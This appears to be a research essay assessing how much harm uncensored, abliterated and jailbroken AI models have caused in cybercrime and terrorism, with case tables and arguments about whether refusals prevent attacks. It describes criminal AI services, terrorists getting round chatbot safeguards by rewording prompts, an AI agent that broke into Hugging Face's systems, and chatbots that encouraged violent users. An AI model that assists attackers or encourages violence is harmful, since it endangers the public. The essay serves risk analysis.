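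Less is known about the case of a port worker in Kaohsiung. UA.News' *Man detained in Taiwan over theft of more than 230,000 data records* reports that police suspect him of stealing personal records from websites in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Thailand and selling them on the dark web. He allegedly used a hacking program he had created with generative AI. The article does not name the AI system. Almost any recent model can help write such a program if the user describes it innocently, so the case may not have involved an uncensored model.

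### Criminal AI services

Criminals who don't want to run a model can pay for access to one. A 2024 study called such services "Malla", short for malicious LLM applications. According to a summary by Lin and colleagues, the study covered 212 cases and identified eight underlying models, some of them uncensored. The services wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and generated attack code. The small number of models suggests that most sellers were repackaging other people's work. Both the models and the services of that period are now dated.

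In a 2025 study, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models. The main uses were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users also gave newcomers scripts and detailed instructions for building cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, two commercial criminal chatbots.

Thirty-two listings is very few compared with the more than 11,000 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face, but it is a poor measure of use, because nobody needs a criminal forum to download a free model and thousands of people can use one good set of instructions. The prominence of erotic role-play suggests that much of the interest, even on these forums, has little to do with hacking.

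A newer service, Luciferus, appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026. Markovic reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) that the seller advertised a model that answers without moral restrictions for $35 to $75 a month. The service's website listed lower prices, from $22 to about $47. The seller claimed the model was proprietary and had 120 billion parameters. The security company Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models.

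Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and it returned source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so their test showed little more than that the model complied with the request. Markovic mentions no victims. Luciferus is good evidence that people are trying to sell uncensored models to criminals, but not that anyone has used it to cause harm.

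Other sellers offer jailbroken access to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. This gives the seller a more capable model, and the AI company pays for the hardware. TeamT5's chief analyst told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Western models are highly sought-after among Chinese hackers, even though their safeguards take more effort to get round.

A service that relies on a jailbreak stops working if the AI company fixes the jailbreak or bans the account. A seller with an uncensored model avoids that risk but has to pay for computing, which is expensive for a large model. As open models get closer to closed ones in ability, more sellers should find uncensored models worth the cost. Sophos already describes Luciferus as the more stable option. Buyers may not notice the change, since they have little way of checking which model they are using.

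### An investigation that closed models blocked

Refusals can also hinder victims. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July 2026 break-in. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, the logs covered more than 17,000 actions and were full of real attack commands, so the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

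The team used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that the attacker's data and the stolen passwords never left the company.

This is a benefit of open weights, but Hugging Face is the only source for the time saved. The Decoder points out that the company has a commercial interest in presenting open models as indispensable. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

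When the company first described the break-in, it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. If OpenAI had not traced the attack to its own agents, the break-in might have been recorded as a possible case of harm from an uncensored model.

### Documented harm by type of model

| Type of model | Main cases | Documented result | Evidence for the type of model |
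|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored | BOSSAI | Access or data at about 10 organisations in three countries | Acronis only |
| Ordinary open-weight | Unit 42's DeepSeek case; three groups that TeamT5 tracks | Data from three systems, which the hacker attacked by hand; no total for the three groups | Logs in both cases, though TeamT5 is less certain about one group |
| Closed | Claude Code attacks of 2025; break-in at a Taiwanese technology company | Attempts against 30 organisations; access to at least one company's systems | Anthropic's disclosure; TeamT5 |
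| Unidentified | Attack on Taiwan's government; Kaohsiung port worker | At least 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records; over 230,000 personal records | None |

These figures are too different to rank the types of model by the harm they have done. A list of home telephone numbers is much less sensitive than a government personnel file, and an attempted break-in may do no damage. None of the accounts gives total financial losses, and in many of the cases the hackers might have succeeded without AI.

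The documented harm from uncensored models in cybercrime is therefore small, consisting mainly of stolen data and, if the prosecutors are right, funeral businesses exploiting grieving families. BOSSAI's hackers are not known to have killed or injured anyone or to have disrupted an ambulance service. Even if everything in the unidentified row involved uncensored models, the total harm would be far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

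The accuracy of this estimate depends on investigators' ability to identify the model used, which has often taken luck. Acronis and Unit 42 identified the models because the attackers had left their own servers open. More careful hackers would leave much less evidence. Most of the intrusions of October 2026 are still unexplained, and if investigators traced the $6 billion Binance theft to an uncensored model, the harm from that case alone would exceed the total in the table.

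## Recorded use of AI models in terrorism and mass violence

Terrorists and other mass attackers have used AI to prepare for violence, but almost all the tools named in public accounts are mainstream chatbots such as ChatGPT. The most widely quoted figures come from an incident tracker run by the charity Tech Against Terrorism. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the charity's press release of 1 July, reports more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the charity links them to more than 70 deaths.

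### What the tracker counts

The press release does not define "linked". The term probably covers every death in an attack whose perpetrator had used an AI tool at some stage, even if the attacker would have done the same without it. The number of deaths that would not have happened without AI could be much lower than 70, or even zero.

The link between AI and an attack can be loose, as it was in New Orleans. On 1 January 2025, a man inspired by the Islamic State (ISIS) drove a truck into a crowd there, killing 14 people and wounding dozens. The attack may have reached the scale of a catastrophe, depending on how many of the wounds were serious. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that MEMRI, an organisation that monitors extremist media, included the attack in a study of terrorists' use of AI. The terrorism researchers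 Broekaert and Clarke write that the attacker had scouted the area with smart glasses, but he could have done much the same with a phone. Tech Against Terrorism does not say whether its tracker includes this attack. If it does, the attack accounts for up to a fifth of the deaths the tracker links to AI.

The press release also doesn't list the cases or sort them by type of model, so readers can't tell how many involved an uncensored model, an ordinary open-weight model or a closed chatbot. A separate database of plots and attacks in 2025 is no more specific. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, write that attackers used "freely available AI products" to learn skills, picture a planned attack and refine their tactics. That phrase could describe the free version of ChatGPT or a model downloaded from Hugging Face.

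Thirty cases is a small number compared with terrorism overall. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks and 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union in 2025 alone, while the tracker covers the whole world and includes mass violence that is not terrorism. The tracker must miss some cases, because police do not always look for AI use or publish what they find.

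### Individual cases

Public accounts of seven individual cases describe what the attacker or suspect used AI for, and all but one of them identify the tool.

| Case | AI tool | Recorded or alleged role |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Replika, a companion chatbot | Encouraged a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Smart glasses | Scouting |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Planning an explosion |
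| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT | Research, and help with a manifesto |
| New York, June 2025 | Not identified | Help with making a bomb, according to the suspect |
| Miami, September 2025 | Google's Gemini | Encouraged an armed mission, according to a lawsuit |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Explained how to make a weapon, according to investigators |

Five of the seven cases involved a closed commercial chatbot, and none is known to have involved an uncensored model. These cases are not a random sample of the tracker, and some may not be in it. News outlets are also more likely to report that an attacker used ChatGPT than that he used an obscure model.

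The Finnish case has some of the best evidence, because it comes from court records. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* reports that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing. GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, adds that he used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack, in which he wounded three pupils at a school. A knife attack needs little technical knowledge, so he could probably have carried it out without ChatGPT. GNET considers it difficult to determine what difference AI made in this case or in the Las Vegas and New York cases.

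The Delhi car bombing killed more than a dozen people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026. The charge sheet reportedly says that a suspect connected to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. A tracker could reasonably link all the deaths to ChatGPT, although the advice that investigators describe was about the rocket, not the car bomb. Because the suspect also used YouTube, even the rocket is only partial evidence of uplift from ChatGPT.

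### Boko Haram's chatbots

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published the most detailed account so far of an armed group's use of AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-eastern Nigeria. They said both of the group's main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, the tools were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

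Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, but the fighters seem to have used the companies' own services. Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* reports that foreign trainers brought laptops with privacy software, and that members had accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. One former commander described a unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered workspace and answered questions for senior fighters.

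Juelich told the news agency AFP that adoption had been "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Her best-known example is a commander who asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the trenches around Nigerian army bases. Dexter Ingram, a former State Department counter-terrorism official, writes in his commentary *the handler was the app* that mechanics then adjusted the motorcycles, the riders practised over trenches of their own, and the fighters captured the base.

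This is the clearest claim in any of these cases that AI advice changed the outcome of an attack, but it is unproven. The group also had mechanics and riders willing to practise until they succeeded, who might have solved the problem without a chatbot. Ingram notes that the study relies on testimony, without chat logs or forensic evidence, and does not prove that the fighters became measurably more lethal. The interviews cover 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer models. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Juelich herself acknowledges the study's limits and sees possible uplift today only in planning attacks and solving practical problems.

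### Encouragement

A chatbot can also contribute to violence by encouraging someone who already has violent ideas. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a Replika chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. A court later sentenced him to nine years. He did not need the chatbot's help to use the crossbow or find the Queen's home, so any influence it had must have been on his resolve.

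Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, had been using Gemini for shopping lists and travel plans. Ingram describes a lawsuit in which his father alleges that within two months Gemini had convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him. The suit alleges that Gemini then sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami's airport and stage an accident that would leave no witnesses. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself three days later. Google says Gemini repeatedly identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis line. No court has ruled on the claims.

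If the allegations are true, the chatbot supplied the motive as well as the encouragement, which is much more than Chail's did. But neither case shows what removing refusals would add. Both men used commercial products, and both chatbots seem to have gone along with a user's fantasy without being asked for anything that looked like dangerous information. A safeguard against giving bomb-making instructions would not have prevented either exchange.

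SOFX describes tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as teenagers planning attacks. Only one of the ten chatbots explicitly encouraged violence, though eight gave some assistance. Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 per cent of tests. An uncensored model might be less likely to discourage violence, since the abliterated models in Fafuła's stock-picking experiment expressed less doubt than the originals. Researchers could test whether such models would also be more encouraging to a violent user without asking for any dangerous information.

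### Evidence about uncensored models

There is very little direct evidence that terrorists use uncensored models. The Counter Extremism Project, an organisation that monitors extremists online, has reported an unverified claim about such a model from a pro-ISIS chat room. People in these chat rooms gain status by appearing capable and dangerous, so the claim may be a boast. The person who posted it could also be an informer or a teenager with no plans. Even if the claim were true, it would show only that a supporter had the model. Anyone can download one in minutes, and most people who do so never attack anyone.

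ISIS supporters' online behaviour is better evidence than their boasts. DW reports that the researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein found extremists exchanging prompts, working out together how to get the answers they wanted from chatbots, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. According to Dnews, researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a pro-ISIS technology forum where members taught one another to get round safeguards. People satisfied with an uncensored model on their own computers would have little reason to do any of this, so at least some of the most committed supporters were still relying on mainstream services.

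ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, seems to worry about surveillance. An English-language magazine it publishes advises supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but not to share details that could expose them, according to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026). An uncensored model running offline would remove that danger. The article's summary of the advice does not mention offline models, which suggests that the magazine's writers either did not know about them or thought them too much trouble for most readers.

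### Does AI give terrorists new abilities?

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. In May 2026 Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study security at Coventry University, argued that fears of AI-enabled terrorism are often overstated. They based this on the technology terrorist groups have chosen in the past, which has mostly been cheap, simple and reliable. These groups have been inventive mainly in finding new uses for ordinary objects. In the 1970s, for instance, the Provisional IRA built bombs with a cheap timer meant to remind drivers when their parking would expire.

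On this view, AI makes terrorists' existing work more efficient, such as writing and translating propaganda and researching targets, but gives them few new abilities. Attackers could scout a building using online maps and photographs long before chatbots existed. Glazzard and his colleagues also point out that Western leaders warned first of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyberattacks, while actual terrorists turned to knives and vehicles. They think that preparing for imagined AI catastrophes takes money and attention from more likely threats.

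Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, answered them in July. He accepts nearly all of their reasoning about how terrorists choose tools but draws the opposite conclusion. An uncensored model on a private computer is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and no company can watch its user or close the account. It should therefore appeal to terrorists by his opponents' criteria. Hadley also argues that a model can help without revealing a decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, it can correct small mistakes, settle doubts and make a lonely person feel that somebody takes his plan seriously. For this reason, he is more concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves than about organised groups.

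In the known cases, attackers mostly used the best-known chatbots, and their weapons included a truck, a knife and a car bomb. This supports Glazzard and his colleagues on terrorists' choice of tools. The cases give less support to the claim that terrorists have made limited use of AI. If Juelich's interviewees are reliable, Boko Haram had trained staff and dedicated AI units by 2024, well before the three published their argument. Glazzard and his colleagues could reply that faster advice on motorcycles and weapons makes the group more efficient without giving it new abilities. But a group that solves its problems faster may also win more battles, so this distinction matters less in a war than in a single attack.

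The cases so far do not support Hadley's forecast about uncensored models. If these models suited terrorists as well as he argues, they should have appeared in at least a few cases. One explanation is that free chatbots are even simpler to use and good enough for what most attackers want. Another is that the largest models need expensive hardware. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier, which disappears when someone offers an uncensored model as an online service, as Abliteration.ai has done since September. Cases also take time to become public, so attackers may have adopted these models more recently.

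Hadley has a stronger case on encouragement. Chail's conversations closely fit Hadley's description, and the allegations about Gavalas go beyond it. Glazzard and his colleagues argue that people become terrorists mainly through contact with other people, and rarely through technology alone. That is probably true of most terrorists, but it would not describe Gavalas if his father's account is right. Two cases are too few to show how often such encouragement happens, and both involved closed products, so they support a warning about chatbots in general more than one about uncensored models.

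Byman and Subrahmanian take a position between the two sides. They expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", making less skilled attackers modestly more competent. Untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor organisation, which better information does not fix. But they also share Hadley's concern that a chatbot could act as a mentor to someone isolated. Their view fits the cases best because it explains why attackers keep using AI even though it is so hard to find an attack that depended on it.

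Their argument about the supply of models is less convincing. They note that Hugging Face held 368,944 text-generation models in May 2026, and that somebody could use any of them to build an extremist chatbot. Most of those models have nothing to do with extremism. In the one criminal case they cite for practical help with weapons, the model named is ChatGPT, which is not open-weight.

### What attackers did when models refused

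Public accounts rarely record whether a model refused an attacker. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the man information that was already public and had warned him against illegal activity. He went ahead despite the warning, and because ChatGPT had answered him, he did not need another model. Some answers in Tech Against Terrorism's tests similarly came with a warning.

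Boko Haram's fighters evidently met refusals, because their trainers taught them how to avoid refusals. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that they "successfully circumvented some safeguards", which implies that other safeguards held. The fighters responded by rewording their questions and using several services. The ISIS supporters who exchange prompts are doing much the same. For these people, refusals were an inconvenience that they could deal with on the same chatbots.

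No terrorist is publicly known to have met a refusal, switched to an uncensored model and then carried out an attack. The BOSSAI hacker did the first two, and perhaps he had more reason to than a terrorist would. He needed a model to carry out thousands of technical actions against other people's computers, and commercial models could detect what he was doing. Someone planning an attack with a knife or a truck can get most of what he wants by asking innocent-looking questions.

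Refusals may have prevented violence that these cases do not capture, because a person who gives up after a chatbot refuses to help does not appear in any court file or tracker. Prosecutors also have more reason to quote the answers a chatbot gave an attacker than its refusals. AI companies could partly fill this gap with their logs, which show how often users ask for help with violence and what they do after a refusal.

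A company that runs a closed model can also warn the police about a threat, though it does not always do so. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police about the threat, but the company did not. No one could have made that recommendation if the shooter had used an uncensored model offline.

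## Explanations of why compliance has not led to catastrophe

Several steps lie between a person's wish to cause harm and the harm itself, and removing a model's refusals changes only one of them. For an uncensored model to contribute to a catastrophe, all of the following must happen:

1. Someone wants to cause serious harm.
2. That person consults a model.
3. The model answers.
4. The answer is correct and adds something to what the person could have found elsewhere.
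5. The person carries out the rest of the plan.
6. Defences fail to stop it.

A change to the third step can matter a great deal or hardly at all, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a serious attack, and 200 of them consult a model. A model that still has its refusals helps 80 of the 200, while an uncensored one helps 190. The number of attacks then depends on how many of those helped go on to succeed.

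| Share of helped people who succeed (invented) | Attacks with the guarded model | Attacks with the uncensored model | Attacks that refusals prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Whatever the success rate, the uncensored model leads to about 2.4 times as many attacks as the guarded one, but the number of attacks that refusals prevent depends heavily on that rate. If 1,000 new would-be attackers appeared each year, refusals would prevent about two attacks a year at a success rate of 2 per cent, and about one every 90 years at 0.01 per cent. At the lower rate, nobody would notice if the refusals disappeared. If something later raised that rate fiftyfold, the same uncensored models would cause roughly one extra attack every two years.

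The example probably overstates the effect of refusals. The 110 people who need the uncensored model could not get past a guarded model's refusals, so they are likely to be less skilled or less persistent than the other 80. If their success rate were 1 per cent and the other 80 people's were 2 per cent, the total with the uncensored model would be 2.7 attacks instead of 3.8.

Each explanation for the small recorded harm changes a different number in the example. If few people want mass harm, the 1,000 is too high. If models are weak, skills are scarce or defenders are effective, the success rate is low. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the 80 should be closer to the 190, and removing refusals would make little difference even if attacks were common. If uncensored models are hard to run, the 190 should be lower.

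Sexual imagery of children is different because the output is itself harmful, without any further step. An image generator whose safeguards have been removed can therefore cause harm as soon as somebody uses it to make such images.

### Few people want mass harm

Attempts at mass killing with biological weapons are very rare. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known efforts by non-state actors to make and spread anthrax or other aerosolised biological weapons. One was by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, in the 1990s. The other was the mailing of anthrax letters to American news organisations and Congress in 2001.

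States have also shown restraint with biological weapons. The Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons programme but never used the weapons in war, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy. The article attributes such restraint to disgust, the risk that a disease will spread back to the attacker's own side, and the norms of the Biological Weapons Convention, though it describes this explanation as partly outdated.

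If biological attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, they should stay rare however good the models become, and crimes involving uncensored models should mostly have ordinary motives. The recorded cases fit this so far. In the clearest one, BOSSAI, the alleged motive was profit.

But the rarity of attempts may partly reflect their difficulty. Some people who want to kill many strangers use a truck because they can get one, and a few of them might choose a more destructive method if it became easy. Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that more groups would consider attacks worthwhile if they became easier. Bleek also concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum. A group that determined would probably use any tool that improved its chances, and with only two known attempts, one more would be a large increase.

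A shortage of motive explains much less about cybercrime, because a large enough theft also counts as a catastrophe and the only motive it requires is greed, which is common.

### Other sources may serve as well

*AI safety is not a model property*, an early 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the fullest case that refusals block little. They argue that someone who asks for a phishing email wants an ordinary-looking message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked page, which the model never receives, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

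They apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of not helping. On disinformation, they cite research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore get accurate summaries from a well-behaved model and add the misleading context himself.

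One argument is that an attacker who hides his purpose can get much of what he needs from a model with its safeguards intact. There is good evidence for this. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, models answered more often when the user claimed to be a researcher, and the terrorists in public cases mostly used mainstream chatbots.

The argument applies less well to hacking agents. A model that writes one email sees little context, but a model that operates a computer during an attack sees the target, the commands and the results. The commercial models in the BOSSAI case saw enough to suspect the hacker. As models do more of the work themselves, their refusals should become better informed, and removing those refusals should matter more.

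Narayanan and Kapoor also write that information on creating pathogens is "readily available on the internet". This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Tech Against Terrorism found in 2026 that many of the models' answers went beyond what an automated web search returned.

They recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond the risk from existing models and other technology. In earlier work with others, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making intimate images without consent. The judgement about software flaws predates GLM-5.3 and needs revisiting.

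A jailbroken closed model is also an imperfect substitute for an uncensored one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the provider can review hundreds of queries from one account, which reveal far more about the user's purpose than any single request. They suggest that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. People who run an uncensored model on a private computer don't face that risk.

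In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay, Cullen (2024) accepts that many safety measures belong outside the model but objects to ruling out measures inside it, because the right place depends on the risk. This is a fair correction, since some requests are plainly dangerous and a model can refuse them without further context. But users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so filtering its training data is a more promising way to act on Cullen's point.

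*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the dispute with older safety engineering. Engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people use it, for example by testing a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly upstream, meaning that researchers study what a model might do in any setting, such as explain how to make a bomb. The developer of an open-weight model has no control downstream, so downstream safety falls to banks, email providers and the police. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these defences place a great burden on the rest of society.

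As models improve, attackers' alternatives to an uncensored open model could become either more or less useful. If providers strengthen the safeguards on closed models, jailbreaks will become harder and uncensored open models will be relatively more valuable to attackers. But each strong open model already public also reduces what the next one adds.

### Open models may have been too weak

A model that answers every question can do little damage if its answers are poor. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues wrote in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (May 2025) that language models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. They thought models of that time were unlikely to be much help to sophisticated, well-funded hackers, who already had the skills and money they needed.

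If uncensored models have done little harm because they were too weak, harm should increase soon after open models become capable enough. This prediction is beginning to look testable in cybersecurity, because intrusions rose sharply in October 2026, a few months after tests showed that open models could attack weakly defended networks.

The timing fits, but it is weak evidence, because nobody has identified the models behind most of those intrusions and closed models also improved that year. Criminals also need time to adopt new tools, and the strongest open models may be too expensive for some of them.

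The weakness of open models is still a good explanation for the small recorded harm up to 2025, but it is a poor reason for confidence about 2027, because open models have been matching closed ones within months. This explanation may hold for longer in biology, since testers have published so little about the strongest open models of 2026. But closed models from mid-2025 already improved written attack plans considerably, so a lack of relevant knowledge is becoming a less convincing explanation in biology as well.

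### Hands-on skill and materials

Historical weapons programmes provide the best evidence that making a weapon takes more than knowing what to do. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected result, however much a programme spends. She argues that this is mainly because the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words.

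Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes, among other examples, how a Russian institute designed a Soviet anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. It took five years to achieve production, and the finished weapon differed from the original.

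The Stepnogorsk staff had far more help than a chatbot can give, including professional colleagues, state funding and the original samples. According to Ouagrham-Gormley, written instructions were not enough because protocols leave out things their authors do without noticing and depend on local conditions, such as water acidity and equipment type, that differ elsewhere. Some knowledge is also held by a team collectively and is lost when its members separate.

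She also criticises threat assessments that stop once somebody has obtained a dangerous organism. Turning an organism into a weapon involves further stages, each of which requires different skills and can ruin the product. Both the American and the Soviet programmes sometimes had contamination problems they could not solve. In an article with the same main title as her book, Ouagrham-Gormley adds that secrecy makes development harder, because people who are hiding a programme cannot share knowledge freely.

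Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these obstacles can hinder a terrorist group. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes a cult with impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation that still failed to make a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties. A shortage of money or will does not easily explain this failure, since the cult had advantages that most lone attackers lack.

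The cult had much more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. If even one in a hundred of those injuries was serious, the attack was a catastrophe by the definition used here, and it happened decades before anyone could have consulted a language model.

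*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), the result of a study lasting several years, compares the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes. Its summary, reproduced in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), calls the biological programme a failure and the chemical one more capable than it had seemed. When he presented the report, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

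Hands-on skill is a stronger barrier in biology than in chemistry. A model's written instructions should be more useful where a trained person can simply follow them. But someone with that training may also be able to find the instructions without a model, which reduces how much the model helps.

If skill is the bottleneck in biology, better answers should improve people's plans much more than their laboratory work, and trials with people found roughly this.

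Unlike a printed protocol, an AI model can respond when something goes wrong. But Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a novice cannot tell whether the model's advice is correct, and that experiments have found critical errors in protocols written by AI. Her argument is persuasive about beginners. She concedes that AI may help experts diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its suggestions in the laboratory. Trained people should therefore benefit first as models improve.

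Her historical evidence is also limited because much of it comes from states that wanted reliable weapons in large quantities. A terrorist group might accept a crude weapon that works once, which would let it skip some of the stages that delayed the Soviet factory.

None of this protects computer networks, because a hacker needs no laboratory and a capable model can do the practical work itself. Better models therefore directly reduce the skill a hacker needs.

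### Why most weaknesses go unexploited

Security researchers faced a similar puzzle about the internet long before uncensored language models existed. In one survey, about 20 per cent of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20 per cent of users lost money each year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) tried to explain the difference.

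Security experts often assume that an attacker will find and exploit a target's weakest point. Florêncio and Herley reply that this describes one attacker pursuing one person. Most internet criminals attack huge numbers of strangers at once and don't know in advance who is careless or rich. An attack makes sense to them only if it pays on average:

expected profit = (1 − P) × (total expected gain from all users attacked) − cost of the attack

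Here P is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. The attacker's expected gain from each user is the chance that the attack works multiplied by the amount gained if it does.

Their best example is an account whose password is the name of the owner's dog. Suppose that 1 per cent of users choose such a password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of users and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 criminals try it, they all reach the same account and have to share the money. If that account holds $100, each criminal makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. The careless user is safe because the attack is not worth anyone's time.

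The model helps explain why alarming demonstrations of AI attacks may not lead to much crime. A demonstration shows that an attack can work once, but a criminal needs to know how often it will work, what it will earn and how much he will spend on failures. Many tasks that an uncensored AI model will agree to do may never make criminals any money.

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley examines two of the attacker's difficulties in more detail. The first is finding suitable targets. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. The second is turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, intermediaries who receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method. Herley argues that the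 supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of stolen passwords does.

Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could undo much of this protection. Until now, an attacker could study one victim closely or attack millions in the same crude way, but doing both cost too much. A model that reads and adapts cheaply could tailor an attack to each victim. Looking for flaws in programs with only a few thousand users could also become worthwhile, and these programs are often poorly protected because few people have tried to attack them.

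A hypothetical attack that earns $100 from one in every 1,000 people targeted brings in an average of 10 cents per person. If it costs a dollar per person, nobody will run it for long. If a model cuts the cost to five cents, the attack becomes profitable even if its success rate stays the same. Harm could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly once attacks cost less than they earn.

In 2025 some of these attacks were still too expensive. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other sensitive information. The models found more than conventional software did, but cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the software. But the price of a given level of ability was falling fast. A small OpenAI model was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

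Cheaper models don't remove all the constraints Herley describes. A model can read a victim's files, but a thief still has to collect the money. Cryptocurrency makes that easier because its transfers usually cannot be reversed, so exchanges lack one of the protections banks have.

Florêncio and Herley say their model covers attackers who want money and do not care whom they attack. It excludes attackers motivated by revenge, fame or espionage, and any who have chosen a particular target. A terrorist does not need to make a profit, and an exchange holding billions of dollars is valuable enough for an attacker to study individually. Their argument therefore explains the lack of widespread small harms better than the lack of catastrophes.

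### The cost of running a large model

Anyone can download a strong uncensored model, but running it privately takes expensive hardware and some skill. If hardware and skill are the main limits on attackers, they should use small or hosted models and get poor results from the small ones. The BOSSAI hacker, who ran weak models and got poor results, fits this prediction.

Running a model seems to cost too little to deter organised criminals, though. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that uses a language model to run an extortion attack. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. The paper compares this with average ransom payments, which had passed $2 million by 2025, and argues that a modest open-weight model on one ordinary server would be enough.

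The claim that smaller open models could reduce the cost to zero is an exaggeration, because somebody still has to pay for the server and electricity. The $0.70 also covers only the cost of using the model. A real gang has to get into the victim's network, negotiate and collect the money, and most of its attempts will fail. But computing would remain a minor expense even if the true figure were a hundred times higher.

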